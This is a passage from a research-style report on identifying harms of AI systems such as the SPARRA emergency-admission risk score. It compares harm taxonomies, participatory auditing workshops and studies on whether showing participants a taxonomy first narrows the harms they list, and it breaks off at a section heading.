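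| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | **Increased inequality:** if scores were too low in one area, planners could give it too few services. | **Power centralisation, devaluation of human effort and competitive dynamics:** these mainly concern the AI industry or the wider economy. **Governance failure:** this is a possible cause, to record separately. **Environmental harm:** monthly scores probably use little energy. |
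| AI system safety, failures and limitations | **Lack of capability:** a score that is too low could lead to missed care. **Lack of transparency:** a GP may be unable to explain a score. | **AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, AI welfare and multi-agent risks:** SPARRA only calculates scores. |

This leaves nine subdomains, some of which are still too broad to test. Privacy, for example, includes both leaking a patient's records and inferring something sensitive from them, and an auditor would need a different test for each.

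Another auditor could reasonably choose differently, perhaps by keeping environmental harm until somebody had measured the energy use. Auditors should therefore record why they dropped each subdomain, so that patients or GPs can ask for it back. The choices also depend on the system staying the same. If Public Health Scotland added a chatbot to explain the scores, toxic content and false information would become relevant.

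At least three plausible harms have no clear place in MIT's taxonomy:

- **Missed care despite an accurate score.** If a practice reviews only patients who score 40 or more, a patient who correctly scores 39 could miss out. The model has made no error, and the practice has treated every group alike.
- **Longer waits for other patients.** Time that a GP spends on people with high scores is not available for anyone else.
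- **Distress.** A patient could be frightened to learn that they have a 90% chance of an emergency admission. MIT's taxonomy mentions emotional dependence on AI, but not fear of a prediction.

An auditor may not need new categories for missed care or distress. Missed care would count as an allocative harm in Shelby's taxonomy, and distress would fit AIAAIC's psychological type.

MIT's subdomains also don't mention that a model's success can make it less accurate after an update. Suppose a high score prompts a GP to help a patient, who then stays out of hospital. If developers later update the model with these records, it may learn that similar patients are at low risk and give them lower scores, so that GPs stop helping them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes how SPARRA could underestimate the risk of high-risk patients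 in this way. An auditor could file the wrong scores under lack of capability, but that subdomain's definition wouldn't prompt anyone to look for this mechanism. Eticas's taxonomy is more helpful here because its sub-group on bias that develops over time explicitly includes feedback loops.

One remedy is to withhold scores from some patients, so that developers can see what happens without the extra care. *Ethical considerations* says any resulting harm would probably be minimal and slow to appear with SPARRA, unlike with a sepsis model, where the danger to patients is immediate. But these patients could miss preventive care, so an auditor would need to add that harm to the list if Public Health Scotland adopted the remedy.

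People without AI expertise have found gaps in existing taxonomies too. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* describes workshops in which 17 of them audited SPARRA and a prototype that helps psychologists and psychiatrists understand young children's bonds with their caregivers. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports that the participants identified impacts that current taxonomies do not consider. Even a careful auditor who screens a taxonomy alone is therefore likely to miss some of what matters to the people affected.

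## Drawing up a local list of harms with stakeholders

Auditors who want a local harm list have to recruit people with a stake in the system, explain it to them, ask how it could affect them, merge their answers and have them rate the result. The SPARRA workshops, which Di Campli San Vito and colleagues ran in late 2024, included all five steps. Participants thought of harms easily but worded them loosely and gave most of them similar ratings.

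### Recruiting participants

The people who use a system are often easier to reach than the people it affects. GPs use SPARRA's scores, for example, but the scores affect patients. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how participatory AI projects recruit, counted 24 papers that involved people who use an AI system's decisions and 14 that involved people subject to those decisions. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) found a wider gap. In its survey, 32% of respondents said their AI system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any of those people.

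The SPARRA researchers first recruited members of the public, advertising through posters, social media and the mailing lists of local community organisations. Of the 96 people who came forward, they chose 12, aged between 20 and 74. They aimed for as varied a group as possible and gave priority to people from under-represented and marginalised groups. Ten returned for the second workshop and nine for the third. Each person received £40 per workshop, so the payments came to about £1,240, not counting staff time or venues.

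The researchers had 96 volunteers, enough to choose a balanced group, but people with little interest in AI or little free time probably didn't volunteer. The group also had no GPs, whom the researchers planned to consult later. A GP could have told the group how practices use the scores, which affects the likelihood of any harm that depends on a doctor's response.

Practical help can bring in some people who would otherwise stay away. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide mainly for city government staff, advises working through community organisations and paying both them and the participants. It also lists an accessible venue, trained interpreters, childcare and snacks. Such help matters for a system like SPARRA because a patient who struggles to get to a GP may also struggle to get to a two-hour workshop.

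### Explaining the system

Participants need to know enough about a system to see how it could affect them. Data & Society, a US research institute, recommends a 90-minute introduction to AI for each group, followed by a separate session on the system itself. The second session starts with a presentation of at least ten minutes and leaves an hour for discussion.

The SPARRA participants said that auditors would need detailed facts about the model's data and performance, along with policies on matters such as privacy, sustainability and transparency. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues worry that supplying all this could overwhelm people who have no technical or medical background. One solution is to give participants a short explanation and let them ask for more. Their questions may also help the auditor find ways the system could fail, for example if a patient asks whether GPs ever see the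 score.

However, an explanation can influence the answers. PHAWM, the project behind the SPARRA workshops, also ran a discussion group for technical professionals in cultural heritage. The group's information sheet listed bias, hallucinations (false statements that an AI system makes up) and misrepresentations as examples of harms. People who read this beforehand will probably think of those three first, so an auditor should keep a copy of whatever participants saw.

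### From an impact matrix to seven harms

In the first SPARRA workshop, participants discussed who should audit the model, when they should do it and what information they would need. Participants then filled in an impact matrix, recording whom the scores would affect and whether each effect would be good or bad. Facilitators listed the bad effects as potential harms, and groups discussed how to evaluate them. Participants also invented 17 auditors to represent the kinds of people who might audit the model. Most of the stakeholders they named came from outside the organisation running the system.

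Starting with the people affected makes the task easier for someone who has never audited anything. A participant does not need to know what an allocative harm is to say that a patient without a car might miss out. The matrix also records benefits, but the list of harms that the facilitators made from it does not include them.

PHAWM's wider health study covered SPARRA and the prototype for assessing children's bonds with their caregivers. The University of Glasgow reports that the researchers initially focused on risks and harms, but participants were keen for audits to capture benefits too. An audit that records that some patients wait longer is incomplete if it leaves out that others get earlier appointments.

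Before the second workshop, the facilitators reduced the participants' answers to seven harms. The one participants later ranked first was "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses". This concern is plausible and serious, but an auditor would still have to clarify much of it.

| Element | Wording in the entry | What an auditor still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
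| Cause | None, though participants assumed that these patients had too little data in the system | Do these patients really have fewer records? |
| Mechanism | "Inaccurate scores" | Are the scores too high or too low? |
| People affected | "Patients with low resource access" | Does this mean money, transport, a nearby GP or something else? |
| Harm | "Untimely diagnoses" | Which illnesses do doctors diagnose late, and what happens to the patients? |

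The entry also leaves out the GP's response to the score. SPARRA predicts emergency admissions and does not diagnose anything, so a low score could delay a diagnosis only if it led a GP to see the patient later or not at all. An auditor who overlooked this might test the scores without checking what GPs did with them.

Di Campli San Vito and colleagues concluded that people can state harms fairly easily, but perhaps not very precisely or concisely, and that they need more support. A facilitator could provide some of it by asking the questions in the table while the participants are still in the room. Rewording the harms afterwards is riskier because it can change their meaning. If an auditor changed "low resource access" to "few medical records", the harm would be easier to measure but would no longer cover a poor patient with a long medical history. Participants should therefore see and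 approve any new wording.

Merging entries carries a similar risk. One participant might worry that low scores delay treatment for people in remote areas, and another that they delay it for people in insecure jobs. A facilitator could reasonably combine the two concerns, but they might need different remedies. Keeping the original statements alongside the merged list would let an auditor separate the concerns again.

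### Rating the harms

In the second workshop, participants rated each of the seven harms for likelihood and impact. The group clearly considered inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access the most important harm, and rated the other six similarly. The researchers therefore knew which harm to examine first, but had little guidance on what to examine next.

With so few raters, small differences in average ratings mean very little. Suppose ten people rate a harm from 1 to 5. If one of them changes a 2 to a 5, the average rises by 0.3, which could reorder several harms with similar scores. Auditors would do better to treat such harms as tied than to rank them.

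The ratings may also be close because participants could know little about likelihood. The facilitators introduced the measures of SPARRA's performance and fairness only after the rating exercise. A patient can judge how bad a late diagnosis would be, but can hardly know how often a wrong score leads to one. It would make sense to record impact and likelihood separately, rely on participants for impact, and revise the likelihood ratings when there is some evidence.

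Participants may give a harm a low rating without considering it acceptable. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, 110 people evaluated 13 government decision systems described in scenarios. They applied their ideas of fairness consistently and paid attention to the details of each case, but the study also found a gap between recognising bias and prioritising it. An auditor who deleted every harm below a certain rating could therefore lose harms that participants had correctly identified.

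### Finding harms by using a system

People can also look for harms by trying a system themselves. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, 21 people did this with a search engine for Wikipedia articles. The researchers recruited these participants, most of them under 35, from 32 applicants on a university campus. Each participant attended one of three two-and-a-half-hour workshops in November and December 2025.

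The group began by auditing TikTok against part of the EU's Digital Services Act, to learn what an audit involves. The facilitators then showed them a live Wikipedia search for "chemist", which returned biographies with little variety in gender or ethnicity. Participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance came up most often, but they also wanted accuracy, fairness and freedom from commercial influence.

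They then used two ranking models to search for "famous doctor". BM25 matches the words in a query, so it returned many irrelevant pages. MonoT5, the model whose results favoured European men, ranks pages by meaning. In another task, they could filter the results, see more information about each article and switch on an automatic fairness setting. After each task, they marked their concerns on a diagram of the search process, from the collection of articles to the screen.

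Finally, participants filled in a matrix that linked the qualities they cared about to the possible consequences of search. The researchers used these discussions to produce a taxonomy with four categories.

| Category | Examples of participants' concerns |
|---|---|
| Epistemic (affecting what people know or believe) | Misinformation; misplaced trust; the effort of judging whether a source is credible |
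| Representational | Missing minority perspectives; results that are too alike |
| Infrastructural | Unclear sources; no way to challenge results; vulnerability to manipulation; a few companies holding too much power |
| Downstream social | Political polarisation; stronger stereotypes; unfair advantages for content optimised for AI |

Several of the infrastructural concerns are mechanisms or causes of harm. For example, unclear sources can lead someone to believe a false claim, but an auditor still has to identify what that person loses. The taxonomy also reflects some of the researchers' choices. They showed participants the lack of diversity in the "chemist" results before asking about "famous doctor", and revealed a manipulated search result before the final discussion. Participants might have raised both concerns anyway, but the workshop does not show whether they would have.

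The researchers argue that an audit led by experts would largely miss many of these harms. But they did not ask experts to audit the same search engine, and they cite an earlier expert audit in which image searches for "CEO" returned mostly white men. An expert could well have noticed the same pattern among famous doctors. The participants' more distinctive contribution was the idea that repeatedly seeing Western sources over many searches could distort a person's knowledge, which an auditor could not detect by measuring a single search.

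Some tools are meant for people who find a harm on their own, outside a workshop. *All Eyes on the Ranker* describes WeAudit, which guides individual users through documenting harms from text-to-image systems and then generates reports for the practitioners who work on those systems. Users may notice a harm but describe it in a way that developers cannot act on, and WeAudit addresses this common problem.

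Image generators suit this approach because a user can see the result and repeat the request. A patient with a SPARRA score has much less to report, because someone with a score of 12 has no way to tell that it should have been 30.

### Sorting harms with the 4Cs

The 4Cs, which the organisation Queer in AI used in *Queering the Audits*, began as a way for researchers to classify online risks to children. The categories concern a person's relationship with a system:

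- **Content:** what the system produces, labels, flags or promotes.
- **Conduct:** the behaviour it enables or makes normal.
- **Contact:** the connections it creates or breaks between people.
- **Contract:** the terms on which people use it or work for it.

The organisers chose the 4Cs partly because participants could apply them without knowing how a model works. They also thought the categories could apply to any group of users. Their other reasons were that children and queer people have both often been denied a say over their own lives, and that some children are queer.

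Sixteen people took part in the 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Each of the four groups had a worksheet for identifying harms at five stages, from defining the problem to evaluating the finished system, with prompts such as "Who decided this problem needs solving?"

| Scenario | Content | Conduct | Contact | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot for queer youth | Advice that treats queer identities as an illness | People in crisis follow advice from an untested system | The chatbot replaces professional care | Users cannot understand the privacy terms |
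| Chatbot funded by advertising | Advertisements for conversion therapy | Advertisers exploit what users say about coming out | Users end up in hostile online spaces | Users pay for a "free" service with intimate data |
| Moderation of sexual images | The system removes drag performers' posts | Creators censor themselves | Online communities break up | Creators cannot contest a removal |
| Labelling of hateful content | Queer workers see constant abuse | Simple labels lead workers to mark queer culture as harmful | Secrecy agreements cut workers off from support | Workers have low pay and no safe way to complain |

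The worksheet probably helped participants look beyond the system's output. Without the contact category, a group discussing image moderation might have listed wrongful removals but not the loss of a community. Participants also recognised that, for a queer person who cannot safely see a therapist, the benefit of access to a chatbot might outweigh its harms.

Across the four scenarios, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. They also noticed that the people most exposed to harm had the least power to challenge those decisions. The organisers acknowledge that the worksheet may have produced some of this agreement, since every group answered similar questions.

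The organisers did not run a conventional technical audit of the same systems for comparison, so they accept that they cannot show that their method finds harms such an audit would miss. They present the workshop as a proof of concept. The published findings also combine the participants' comments with evidence from other research, which makes it difficult to judge how much the participants contributed in half an hour.

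None of the participants had formal training in auditing, but all had technical backgrounds in AI, so a group of patients might find the worksheet harder. The participants also examined types of system rather than specific products, so their results would need more work to become local harm lists. For example, a team auditing a particular therapy chatbot could use the first row as a set of questions, then check that product's training data and privacy terms.

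The 4Cs seem less suited to SPARRA. They describe a relationship between a person and a system, but a patient may not know that the system exists. Missed preventive care might count as a contact harm, since the score affects whether a GP gets in touch, but few patients would think to look for it under that heading.

### The PHAWM workbench

PHAWM released its own auditing tool in February 2026, after developing it through workshops with people in health care and cultural heritage. The University of Glasgow describes an audit in four stages:

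1. The person or organisation starting the audit, known as the instigator, explains the AI system in plain language.
2. The instigator invites stakeholders, including people who use the system and people its decisions affect.
3. Participants identify good and bad impacts, choose ways to measure them, and assess the system. Each participant sets their own criteria, and the system passes or fails against them.
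4. The instigator collects the results, identifies areas of concern and uses them to draw up action plans.

This design protects individual judgements better than the SPARRA workshops did. Nobody has to merge the participants' concerns before they assess the system, so an unusual concern can still appear in the results. The disadvantage is that the instigator has to interpret those results. If a system passes nine people's criteria and fails three people's, the overall figure looks good, but the three may be the only disabled participants.

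People in the wider health study found pass and fail too restrictive. They suggested a third option for impacts that fit neither, but the announcement of the tool mentions only pass and fail.

O'Hara and colleagues prefer the word "event" to "harm". They define an event as something that an AI application triggers, that may affect people or other entities, and that has associated metrics. Auditors can assess an event's likelihood and size. Participants can record a consequence as an event before they agree on whether it is harmful, and they can also record benefits.

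However, "event" suggests something sudden, whereas some harms develop slowly, such as a patient's declining trust in doctors. The definition also requires metrics, so a participant might leave out something important because they cannot think how to measure it. PHAWM still uses the older word, "harm", in its name and in brackets after "events" on the information sheet.

O'Hara and colleagues present the methodology as a clickable diagram. The auditor first chooses between predictive AI, such as a risk score, and generative AI, then indicates how much access they have to the system. Each path leads to a series of steps, with definitions of technical terms and links to fuller guidance. Auditors with no access to SPARRA's code would therefore follow different steps from a team at Public Health Scotland. When O'Hara and colleagues published the diagram in 2025, they had refined it through workshops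 but had not yet tested it across different fields.

It is unclear whether the finished tool offers preset categories of harm. Neither the University of Glasgow's announcement nor the University of Sheffield's version of it mentions any. Sheffield's version emphasises that people can review AI "based on issues that are important to them", which suggests an open approach. But the SPARRA participants asked for an existing taxonomy, and O'Hara and colleagues associate predictive systems with concerns about bias and generative ones with misinformation and offensive output. Anyone planning to use the tool would need to check whether it prompts participants with categories like these.

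### What participants find and miss

People affected by a system are good at connecting its behaviour to the rest of their lives. The SPARRA participants connected scores to access to resources. A team working only from the model's data could not have done this, because SPARRA does not use or record income or employment. PHAWM's health study also found impacts missing from current taxonomies. But participants can report only what they notice, and they may overlook a plausible result.

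*All Eyes on the Ranker* tested this by planting a fault. The researchers asked participants to search for "Tylenol", a painkiller, using MonoT5. One biography normally came 17th in the results. The researchers moved it into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. They showed only those five results to make the manipulation easier to spot.

Participants at first accepted the results as genuine. They questioned the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely at individual results. One participant then noticed that the biography's summary read strangely and repeatedly mentioned Tylenol.

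The researchers think participants trusted MonoT5 because it had performed well in earlier tasks. This is plausible, since people described the system as understanding what they meant. However, everyone saw the manipulated results in the last task of a long session, and nobody saw similarly manipulated results from BM25. Tiredness or not knowing what to look for could also explain the result. Whatever the reason, being asked to audit the system did not make people suspicious enough to find the fault unaided.

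Participants would have even less chance of finding a comparable fault in SPARRA, because a wrong score looks exactly like a correct one, whereas the search results contained some odd text. Security weaknesses and errors in the underlying data are similarly hard to see. Auditors should therefore have specialists look for hidden faults, and should not assume a system is free of them because a local list doesn't mention any.

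A single workshop can also miss harms that take time to develop. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), a position paper, argues that systems which adapt to each user can cause harms that emerge only through continued use. For example, someone who tries a companion chatbot for an hour is unlikely to find out that they would depend on it after six months. Auditors could ask long-term users to keep diaries, or bring the same group back after the system has been in use for a while. The SPARRA participants also wanted audits to be continuous, especially before release and after every major change.

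The remaining gaps depend on who was invited. In the search audit, the participants were all users, so nobody spoke as a writer whose articles the ranking might place too low for readers to notice. Inviting more users of the same kind would not solve this problem. The researchers recommend including content creators, platform workers and more marginalised communities in future.

### Token participation

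Organisations can consult people without giving them any influence. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the outside groups respondents involved most were typical users (58%) and experts in the field (23%). The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and usability (41%). Earlier involvement tended to be a few small consultations. People testing a prototype can usually say that a screen is confusing, but by then it is rather late to say that the organisation is solving the wrong problem.

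O'Hara and colleagues respond to the criticism of "participation-washing" by letting users lead the audit. Participants decide which impacts count and how to judge them. But in the four stages of PHAWM's tool, the instigator still describes the system, chooses whom to invite and decides what to do about the results, so a company could follow the process faithfully without changing anything.

Communities have more control if they also choose the system. In Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, community members first identify an AI system that worries them, such as a hiring algorithm or a crime prediction tool. An organisation cannot then steer them towards its safest product. However, the community may find it harder to obtain data, because the organisation running the system has not agreed to take part.

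Data & Society advises agencies to consult people while still defining the problem, so that residents' concerns can lead to a different solution. It also recommends publishing the assessment, sharing it with the communities that took part and giving the public somewhere to send later questions. SPARRA had been in use for more than a decade when the workshops took place, so the participants could not influence its original design, though their list could still affect later versions.

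Participants in PHAWM's health study similarly wanted affected people to be involved from the design stage and to know who was running an audit. In the search audit, participants welcomed more information about the rankings but also wanted to correct or report bad results. One participant compared the filters to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The researchers warn that transparency without a means of redress can create an "illusion of accountability".

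Token participation would be easier to detect if the organisation replied in writing to every entry on a local list, saying what it had changed, what it still needed to find out, or why it had decided not to act. For SPARRA, the reply to the top-ranked harm would have to address the missing information about patients' access to resources. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues suggest that developers may need to collect more data when an audit identifies a harm they cannot measure. Doing so would be expensive and raise its own privacy concerns, but without the data, the participants' main worry could remain on the list indefinitely without being tested directly.

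## Whether to show participants a taxonomy before they list harms

An auditor who wants both a taxonomy and a local harm list has to decide which comes first. Participants can see the taxonomy before listing harms, list harms before seeing it, or alternate between the two in short rounds. The SPARRA participants asked for a taxonomy, but nobody has established when they should see it. A few published experiments come close to comparing the three orders, but none appears to do so directly.

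### The case for each order

The main reason to show participants the categories first is that people overlook some harms. A patient who is worried about missed care may never think about privacy unless they see it listed. Categories also give people words for experiences they would otherwise struggle to describe.

The main objection to showing a taxonomy first is that it can cause fixation, the tendency to stay close to examples one has just seen. If a SPARRA group began with MIT's "unequal performance across groups", it might spend the whole session comparing age groups and never ask about patients who miss out on care despite an accurate score.

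Asking for participants' own harms first avoids this and records what people thought before they saw any categories. But some people will have little to say at the start, and they may be tired by the time the taxonomy appears. Alternating rounds would help people who get stuck, though the taxonomy could influence everything they list after the first round.

Experiments on creative work support both sides. *Timing Matters* (2025), a study of writers who use AI, cites research in which early or repeated exposure to examples made people more creative, and an experiment in which seeing other people's ideas made brainstorming less varied. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes similarly conflicting results in design work. In one experiment, generative AI seemed to reduce people's fixation, while in another, AI images increased it and left people with fewer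 and less original ideas.

The randomised experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) are a closer parallel, because some people had help from a language model before taking a test without it. People who had no help beforehand tended to produce more original ideas in the test. Telling people to think harder may not reduce fixation. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning had no meaningful effect on people's fixation. However, none of these people were listing harms, and an auditor needs relevant harms more than original ones.

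### AHA!: prompts that describe a failure

A prompt can also describe how a system fails and leave people to supply the harm. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, developed a method of this kind:

1. The user describes an AI system and how people will use it.
2. A language model suggests stakeholders, and the user edits the list.
3. The user chooses problematic behaviours, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant.
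4. The tool writes a short scenario for each pair of stakeholder and behaviour, with an unfinished sentence about how "you" may be harmed.
5. Crowdworkers and a language model complete the sentence.

The researchers tried this on five imagined systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease. They collected 4,113 answers from 98 crowdworkers and the language model GPT-3, and judged only 7% of them not meaningful. The type of failure affected the answers. More of them concerned representational harms when a content moderation system missed toxic posts, and more concerned allocative harms when it wrongly flagged harmless ones.

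Some scenarios named a harm, such as financial strain, while others left it open. Naming the harm significantly changed the mix of answers for all five systems. For hiring and loans, naming financial concerns produced more answers about allocative harms. A category can therefore steer what people write, although GPT-3 wrote some of the answers and the prompt nearly determined the reply. A taxonomy with 24 headings would probably steer people less strongly towards any one heading.

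Crowdworkers and GPT-3 together produced a wider range of harms than either did alone. For hiring, their combined answers averaged 13.6 kinds of harm per stakeholder, compared with 11.1 for crowdworkers alone and 10.9 for GPT-3 alone. But there were about twice as many combined answers, so some increase was likely anyway. GPT-3 is also long out of date. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) noted that language models asked for AI risks often default to generic concerns such as privacy or bias. Showing people a model's examples first could therefore focus their attention on harms that taxonomies already cover.

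Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine responsible AI professionals, who brainstormed harms and then looked at AHA!'s results. All nine found sensible harms in the results that they thought they would have missed. One had not considered the stress on content moderators. Some thought AHA! would help untrained teams get started, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first and then use it as a check.

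The nine researchers recommend using AHA! mainly as a check after brainstorming. This seems sensible, but it is only their opinion, because they all brainstormed first and so couldn't compare the two orders.

### Farsight: a taxonomy against generated examples

*Farsight* (2024) comes closest to testing how a taxonomy affects the lists people write later. Its 42 participants worked at a large technology company and had experience writing prompts for language models. They first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, harms that an email summariser might cause. Each participant then used one of three tools, assigned at random, to list harms from a system that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

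Fourteen people used each of three tools. Farsight shows news reports of AI incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, stakeholders and harms, which people can edit. Farsight Lite has fewer features. The third tool was a document that combined Microsoft's harm modelling guide with Shelby's taxonomy.

| Tool | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
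| Microsoft's guide with Shelby's taxonomy | −0.14 |

Many people who used the document described the taxonomy as a "mental checklist" that gave them language for thinking about harms, but they listed no more harms afterwards than before. The researchers suspect that the document was demanding to use and left three participants with less energy for the last task.

This counts against giving people a long taxonomy at the start, but it is not evidence of fixation, because the researchers didn't check how many of the harms they counted fell outside Shelby's categories. They also could not separate the taxonomy's effect from that of Microsoft's guide. They found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of the harms, but their raters barely agreed with one another (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they could have missed a real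 change in quality.

### Stories before listing

Seeing material before listing harms does not always narrow people's ideas. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, to describe the benefits and harms of consumer health systems. One group had no help, another first read short stories about the systems helping or harming someone, and a third discussed such stories with simulated experts. The researchers then sorted the harms into 17 of Shelby's subtypes.

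Without stories, 79% of the harms concerned health and well-being, lost services or benefits, or privacy. Entropy, which is higher when harms are spread more evenly across subtypes, was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with discussion, equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common subtypes. These figures need some caution because the two coders agreed only moderately (0.44 on the same kind of scale) and an irrelevant harm can raise entropy as much as a relevant one.

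The kind of story people read may also affect how many new harms they list. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, asked 29 practitioners to list harms from their own projects, first without stories and then after reading two. Some read ordinary stories by a language model, and others read "sticky" ones, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. Readers of sticky stories added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for the others.

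Everyone first did the task without stories, so trying it a second time could explain some of the gains, as Nahar and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of story, but readers of sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as readers of ordinary stories (16.6 minutes against 8.3), which may explain part of the difference between them. One reader of ordinary stories asked whether they could copy one in as an answer, and participants could easily copy from a taxonomy too.

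Neither team tested a taxonomy, so it is unclear whether adding stories to one would prevent fixation. Examples and definitions may have different effects. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that AI testers provoked harmful output more often when their instructions included examples and less often when the instructions defined the harm, but people may respond differently.

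### ECHO: choosing from a closed list

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, went further than showing people a taxonomy and had them choose their answers from one. They applied the method to disease diagnosis and hiring:

1. GPT-4 suggested stakeholders, and the researchers kept four for each field. For diagnosis, these were patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and the healthcare institution.
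2. ChatGPT wrote a short scenario for each of five biases, such as unrepresentative data or using a system for something it was not designed to do. The researchers paired each scenario with each stakeholder.
3. They added a multiple-choice question based on Shelby's harm types, reworded in plain language.
4. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students each answered questions on two scenarios, choosing up to two harms each time. ChatGPT answered them all too.
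5. The researchers kept any harm that at least half the respondents chose. If none reached half, they kept the most popular one and any near ties.
6. They put the results in a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each bias, then used statistical tests to find harms that people chose unusually often for a particular bias.

In one scenario, a hospital's system for assessing pregnancy risk relies too heavily on age, so it could class a young woman with slightly high blood pressure as low-risk. When asked about harm to the patient, 80% of respondents chose "diminished health and well-being".

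A closed list makes answers easy to count and compare. It can show which known harms people associate with a particular failure, and how these harms differ between stakeholders. For example, respondents often thought that developers of a biased diagnostic system would suffer diminished well-being, which an auditor might not expect.

But people cannot report a harm that is missing from the options. Tantalaki and colleagues left out Shelby's social system harms because they are hard to trace to particular decisions in a system's development, so participants could not choose damage to society as a whole. Participants could also give only two answers, so any harm they would have ranked third went unrecorded.

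A gap in the list can also distort the results. For most of the biases, respondents most often chose diminished health and well-being as the harm to the healthcare institution, although institutions don't have health. The researchers interpret this as reputational damage, which is not one of Shelby's types. Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios without violence.

The scenarios also limit what harms participants discover, because they already state the cause. If every SPARRA scenario described a biased score, participants would have no reason to mention care that was missed even though the score was accurate. Adding an "other" box would let people report unlisted harms, but they would still have read the listed options first.

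### Evidence from security checklists

Security analysts have long used checklists to anticipate threats. One of the best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose six categories include tampering and denial of service. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared applying it to each element of a system with applying it to each interaction between elements. The researchers counted correct and incorrect threats but not those people missed. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes another experiment, in which attack trees (diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal) produced more threats than descriptions of misuse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

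These experiments compared one structured method with another. None had a group that listed threats freely, so they cannot show whether a checklist helps people's thinking or narrows it.

Studies of security threat analysis are more useful as a guide to measurement. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE recorded 27 threats and a team using a variant called eSTRIDE recorded 13, but the researchers found that about half of the 27 lacked enough detail. That left 12 correct threats for STRIDE against 13 for eSTRIDE. Counting the harms listed in a workshop could mislead an auditor in the same way. Lists of harms would also be harder to judge than lists of threats, because researchers can often draw up a reasonably complete list of the threats to a small system, but no such list exists for its harms.

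### What to do before there is better evidence

There is good evidence that the wording of a prompt affects which harms people list. Stories seem to broaden the lists, at least in the short term and among people with technical backgrounds. No one yet knows whether seeing a taxonomy first makes people miss local harms, although the Queer in AI organisers suspected that their worksheet made the groups' findings more similar.

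Asking participants to list harms before they see the taxonomy is the safer default, because an auditor cannot make people forget it once they have seen it. The auditor should save this first list, then show a short version of the taxonomy and mark which harms people add afterwards. Participants who get stuck could see a few categories earlier, as long as the auditor records this too.

### A trial to settle the order

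A trial could use SPARRA, with patients, carers and GPs as participants. The researchers would randomly assign them to four groups, balancing the numbers of patients, carers and GPs in each. Everyone would hear the same explanation of the model and then spend an hour listing harms alone, since people working together influence one another.

| Group | Minutes 1–15 | Minutes 16–30 | Minutes 31–45 | Minutes 46–60 |
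|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy first | With taxonomy | With taxonomy | Without | Without |
| Own harms first | Without | Without | With taxonomy | With taxonomy |
| Alternating | Without | With taxonomy | Without | With taxonomy |
| No taxonomy | Without | Without | Without | Without |

The first three groups would each have the taxonomy for 30 minutes. The fourth group would show how many harms people find just by continuing to think.

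The study would mainly compare the "taxonomy first" and "own harms first" groups, and the main outcome would be the number of plausible harms each person lists that the taxonomy does not cover. Each group would need about 64 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or 256 people in total. This is far more than the 29 to 45 people in the Farsight and story studies. The researchers should also measure how many of the taxonomy's relevant categories each person covers, how specific the harms are, and whether people feel that the final list reflects their concerns.

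They would need to fix the rules for counting new harms in advance:

1. Split each answer into single harms and hide which group it came from.
2. Ask patients and GPs outside the trial whether each harm is plausible and clear enough to investigate.
3. Have two coders independently try to place each remaining harm under the taxonomy's written definitions. Count it as new if neither can, and ask a third coder to decide if they disagree.
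4. Merge duplicates, keeping a record of who listed them.
5. Record new mechanisms separately. With MIT's taxonomy, a patient's fear of a high score would be a new harm, but scores that become too low after an update would be a new mechanism for a harm it already covers.

The researchers should count the distinct new harms each group lists, as well as the number each person lists, because an auditor will merge the lists. If 20 people add the same harm, the merged list gains only one entry. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* cites a study in which AI-generated ideas made individual pieces of writing more creative on average but more alike. A taxonomy could similarly improve each person's list while narrowing the merged one.

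If participants who listed their own harms before seeing the taxonomy found more new harms and still covered as much of the taxonomy, auditors would have a strong reason to show it later. If both orders worked equally well on these two measures, auditors could choose whichever one participants found easier. If participants who never saw a taxonomy did as well as the others, there would be much less reason to show one at all, and auditors could use it themselves afterwards to make their results comparable.

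## Joining the two lists in one record

A taxonomy and a local harm list may describe some of the same harms in different words. An auditor using both needs to know which entries overlap, to test each harm once and report it under names that both a regulator and a patient would recognise. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues planned to study how the SPARRA participants' harms relate to existing taxonomies. Health researchers already match patients' own words to standard lists, and an auditor can use much of their method.

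### Three ways to combine the lists

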